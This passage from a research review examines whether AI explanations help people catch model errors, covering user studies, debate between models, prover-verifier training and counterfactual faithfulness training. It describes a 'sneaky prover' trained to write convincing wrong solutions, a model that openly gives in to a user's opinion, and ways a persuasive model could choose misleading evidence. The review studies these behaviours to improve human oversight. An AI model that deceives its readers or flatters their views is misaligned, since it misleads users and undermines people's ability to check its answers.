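People may not bother with a check even when one is available. Suppose that a model is right with probability q, that checking its explanation takes C minutes, and that solving the problem takes S minutes. Someone who checks every answer, and solves the problem whenever the check fails, spends C + (1 − q)S minutes per question. If the checks and solutions are always correct, the time spent for each error avoided is

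C / (1 − q) + S.

If checking an answer takes one minute and solving the problem takes ten, avoiding each error takes an average of 15 minutes when the model is right 80% of the time, and 110 minutes when it is right 99% of the time. Checking every answer is still much faster than solving every problem. But as models improve, checking becomes less worthwhile compared with accepting the answers unchecked, unless the remaining errors are serious.

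*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the effort of checking an AI's answer affects how often people accept wrong ones. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit. Drawing the AI's route made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but it clearly made them accept fewer in mazes of 50 by 50, which are tedious to solve by hand.

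The researchers then gave other participants the same route in words ("left, up, right"). These people accepted more wrong answers than those who saw the line, and about as many as those who saw no explanation. So the information in an explanation doesn't help people catch errors if it takes too much work to use. The result also counts against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting, since the written routes didn't lead people to accept more wrong answers.

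Participants also accepted fewer errors when they earned 50 cents, rather than one cent, for each maze they got right. When the researchers coloured the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall, the 15 people who saw this version accepted no wrong answers. That is a small group, and a program that can detect where the route breaks the rules could simply report that the answer is unsupported. But the result suggests that people reject errors they can easily see.

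The mazes in these experiments made errors easier to catch. Each maze had only one true exit, so any route the model drew to a wrong exit had to pass through a wall. Even a model trained purely to persuade could convince a careful reader only by finding the true exit.

A model can write a sensible case for the wrong disease, so a sensible explanation doesn't show that a diagnosis is right. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, studied 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students. The AI was right in 73% of cases. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right, but lowered their accuracy when the AI was wrong.

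### Evidence next to the answer

Fact-checks are usually harder to verify than a maze solution but easier than a diagnosis, because a document can often settle a claim but may need careful reading. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI had got wrong. Everyone could open the two documents the AI had based each verdict on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

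One group saw only the verdict and how certain the AI was. A second also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty. One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating as much energy as was invested in building it. The explanation of the verdict quoted a document saying that a windmill on a good site could generate that much energy "in three years or less". Readers could open the document and compare it with the explanation.

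| | Right verdicts used (a) | Wrong verdicts used (b) | a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance, so explanations did not clearly make people more willing to use wrong verdicts or better at telling wrong verdicts from correct ones. Explanations may have saved some effort, since people without them were more likely to open all the documents (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups) but made about equally good decisions.

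Warren and colleagues credit the evidence with preventing overreliance. This is plausible, but they had no group without evidence, so the study can't show that it did. Cautious participants could also easily choose "Do more research" without finding the right answer.

Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window as the verdict, which may have mattered a good deal. Only three participants never opened a document, whereas in earlier studies people followed links to outside sources only 10% to 28% of the time. The researchers also hid where the documents came from, and some participants took statistics as a sign of a reliable source. A persuasive model could exploit that habit by choosing evidence with more numbers.

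### Visual puzzles and law questions

The same kind of explanation can help people catch errors on one task but not on another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* compares visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern, with LSAT questions.

In one experiment with the puzzles, people received the AI's help in stages. They got 49.8% right after seeing its answer and 48.8% after also reading its explanation, but the explanation made them more confident. The August 2026 revision of the paper calls this pattern the "persuasion paradox".

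In another experiment, people who read a language model's explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while a separate group who saw a probability for each possible answer recovered from 37.5%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the probability group had only 20 people. The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a different network. The researchers picked separate puzzles for each group so that each AI was right on six and wrong on four, and one AI's mistakes may have been easier to notice.

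ChatGPT-5's explanations did far better on the LSAT questions. The AI was right on 60% of the questions, so we can work out how often people accepted its right answers.

| | Correct decisions | Right answers accepted | Errors recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer alone | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

With explanations, participants made 24 more correct decisions in every 100. About 16 of these came from accepting more of the AI's right answers and 8 from recovering from its errors. These participants were the only group to do better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. They also did better than a group who read human-written explanations from the earlier study by Bansal and colleagues. The increase in correct decisions is well supported, but the increase in recovery is less certain because the paper prints the same test statistic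 for both, which may be a copying mistake.

This result counts against a general conflict between clarity and exposing errors. Participants rated the ChatGPT-5 explanations as clearer than the human-written ones, so a company that chose by clarity ratings would also have chosen the explanations that exposed more errors. Even so, people who received the ChatGPT-5 explanations failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

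The researchers think explanations help more with LSAT questions because the questions are already in words, so a reader can compare each step with the text. With a visual puzzle, the reader has to turn sentences back into shapes. The prompt may be another reason. It required ChatGPT-5 to comment on all four options, and a weak comment on the chosen option is easier to notice next to a better one.

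Probabilities, by contrast, were of little use on the LSAT questions, because ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers as well as right ones. They were more informative on the puzzles. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the AI had decided whenever its top probability was more than 10 percentage points above the next, and the person had decided in all other cases. This rule would have given the highest accuracy of all, without any explanation, but nobody has yet tested it with new participants.

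### Giving reasons on both sides

Designers can make it harder for an explanation to hide an error. One proposal is for the model to give reasons for and against each option without choosing one. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that a medical system could list the evidence that supports or challenges each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. They want people to evaluate these texts as arguments rather than treat them as reports of the model's reasoning. They also suggest using several language models, which might produce different arguments.

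With this design, the model doesn't argue for a single answer. But unless someone rewards it for the quality of its evidence, it can still write an equally smooth case for every option. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose the idea in an opinion paper and report no experiment. Results from other studies are mixed. The LSAT participants did well with comments that covered all four options, but in Palta and colleagues' experiment, people who read arguments for and against an answer became worse at judging common-sense questions. Reasons on both sides probably help most when readers don't already know the answer and can check the reasons against something, such as the text of a question or a patient's test results.

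### Asking for the person's answer first

Another approach keeps the same explanation but changes when people see it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, suggested a replacement and explained it. Some people saw the suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, by having them answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

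| | Help shown immediately | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's choice when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% |

The thinking designs roughly tripled recovery from errors but barely changed overall accuracy, because people did worse when the AI was right. By a rough calculation, the share who chose the right ingredient in those cases must have fallen from about 72% to about 67%. The gap between how often people accepted right and wrong suggestions still grew from about 8 to about 19 points, so they were not just becoming more sceptical of every suggestion.

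The figures in the table combine all three designs. The researchers found no reliable differences among the designs, so there is no evidence that asking first works better than a short delay. None of the designs removed the harm from wrong suggestions. People without AI found the right ingredient in 49% of the same cases.

When the AI was wrong, people also performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, so user ratings would again favour designs that help less in catching errors. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more from the designs that made them think, but they were also the ones who clearly preferred the simpler versions. Buçinca and colleagues suggest interrupting people only in the few cases where it is likely to matter, which would require a way to predict those cases.

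### Setting two models against each other

In a debate, two language models defend different answers and a judge picks the winner. Each model is rewarded for persuading the judge, but unlike an ordinary explanation, a debate also rewards a second model for pointing out what the first left out.

The arithmetic of acceptance changes as well. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the judge has to choose between them. If a is the chance that the judge accepts the right answer, then b, the chance of accepting the wrong one, is

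b = 1 − a.

A single adviser can get more of its answers accepted by making the wrong ones more convincing. In a debate, the judge accepts only one side, so the wrong side can gain acceptance only at the right side's expense. More persuasive debaters will improve the judge's decisions if persuasive skill helps the right side more than the wrong side.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested whether debate helps judges choose the right answer. The debaters could read a story that the judges could not, and could support their claims with quotations that a program had checked against the text. Human judges and weaker language models both chose the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, which is the clearest case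 in this report of optimising for persuasion exposing errors.

The checked quotations probably matter a lot, because the judge can test arguments against them, much as a person can test a path against the walls of the maze. Without them, one debater could invent a sentence and the judge couldn't settle the dispute. Debate could also fail when both models share a false belief, since neither may know how to attack it. The finding mentioned earlier, that models argue more persuasively for what they believe, adds to this worry.

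### Training a model to be easy to check

Kirchner and colleagues tested prover-verifier training on school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A larger model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. The prover earns a reward for right solutions that the verifier accepts when it plays a helpful role, and for wrong ones that the verifier accepts when it plays a sneaky role, as the verifier's opponent. The researchers then retrain the verifier on the sneaky solutions and repeat the process.

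The helpful prover is still trained to win approval, but only for correct answers, and from a checker that has been trained on deliberately misleading solutions. Wen and colleagues trained their models without such a checker. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The method therefore produces a model that is good at misleading people as well as one that explains clearly.

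This training requires problems with known answers, so it suits school mathematics but not most medical or legal advice, where the reward would have to come from someone's opinion of the answer. A prover trained to make its solutions easier to check also solved fewer problems than one trained only to be right.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

The last approach rewards an explanation for helping someone predict what the model would do if the question changed. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) add a hint to a question, such as the user's own opinion, and record the model's reasoning and answer. A second model reads both and predicts what the first would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as a good example for training. If it is wrong, the first model gets up to ten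 attempts to rewrite its reasoning so that the second model predicts correctly.

Reasoning that lists every hint as an influence on the answer would not score well, because it would mislead the second model whenever the hint had made no difference. Cheah and colleagues used a similar reward and also looked for subtler ways to cheat, such as copying so much of the question that the explanation would include any inserted word.

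In one of Hase and Potts's examples, a user asks whether it was morally unacceptable for a woman to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that they think the answer is no. Before training, the model answered "no" and argued that the act was minor. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, but said "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and again answered "no". The training didn't stop the model from giving in to the user, but readers can now see that it did and discount the answer.

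Before training, the second model caught 12% of the answers that depended on a hint, on a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another. After training, it caught 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The improvement carried over to kinds of hint the model had not seen in training. Just telling a model to explain itself faithfully worked much less well.

The training helped far less with hints against an answer, such as a note in the question marking one option as incorrect. Hase and Potts used a score that combines how many hint-driven answers the second model catches with how well it avoids false alarms. The score rose from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. When the researchers changed the questions in more general ways, for instance by asking for the least of something instead of the most, predictions improved by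 only about 2 percentage points. On some sets of questions, even that gain came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Models trained on hints did not improve on these general changes, so a developer would have to know roughly which influences to train for.

The reader in this training was also a language model with one narrow task, and Hase and Potts did not test whether people would notice the admissions or act on them. Many of the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues ignored a highlighted collarbone. An admission in plain words should be easier to understand, but it comes in the middle of a longer text, and a user who only wants the answer may never read it.
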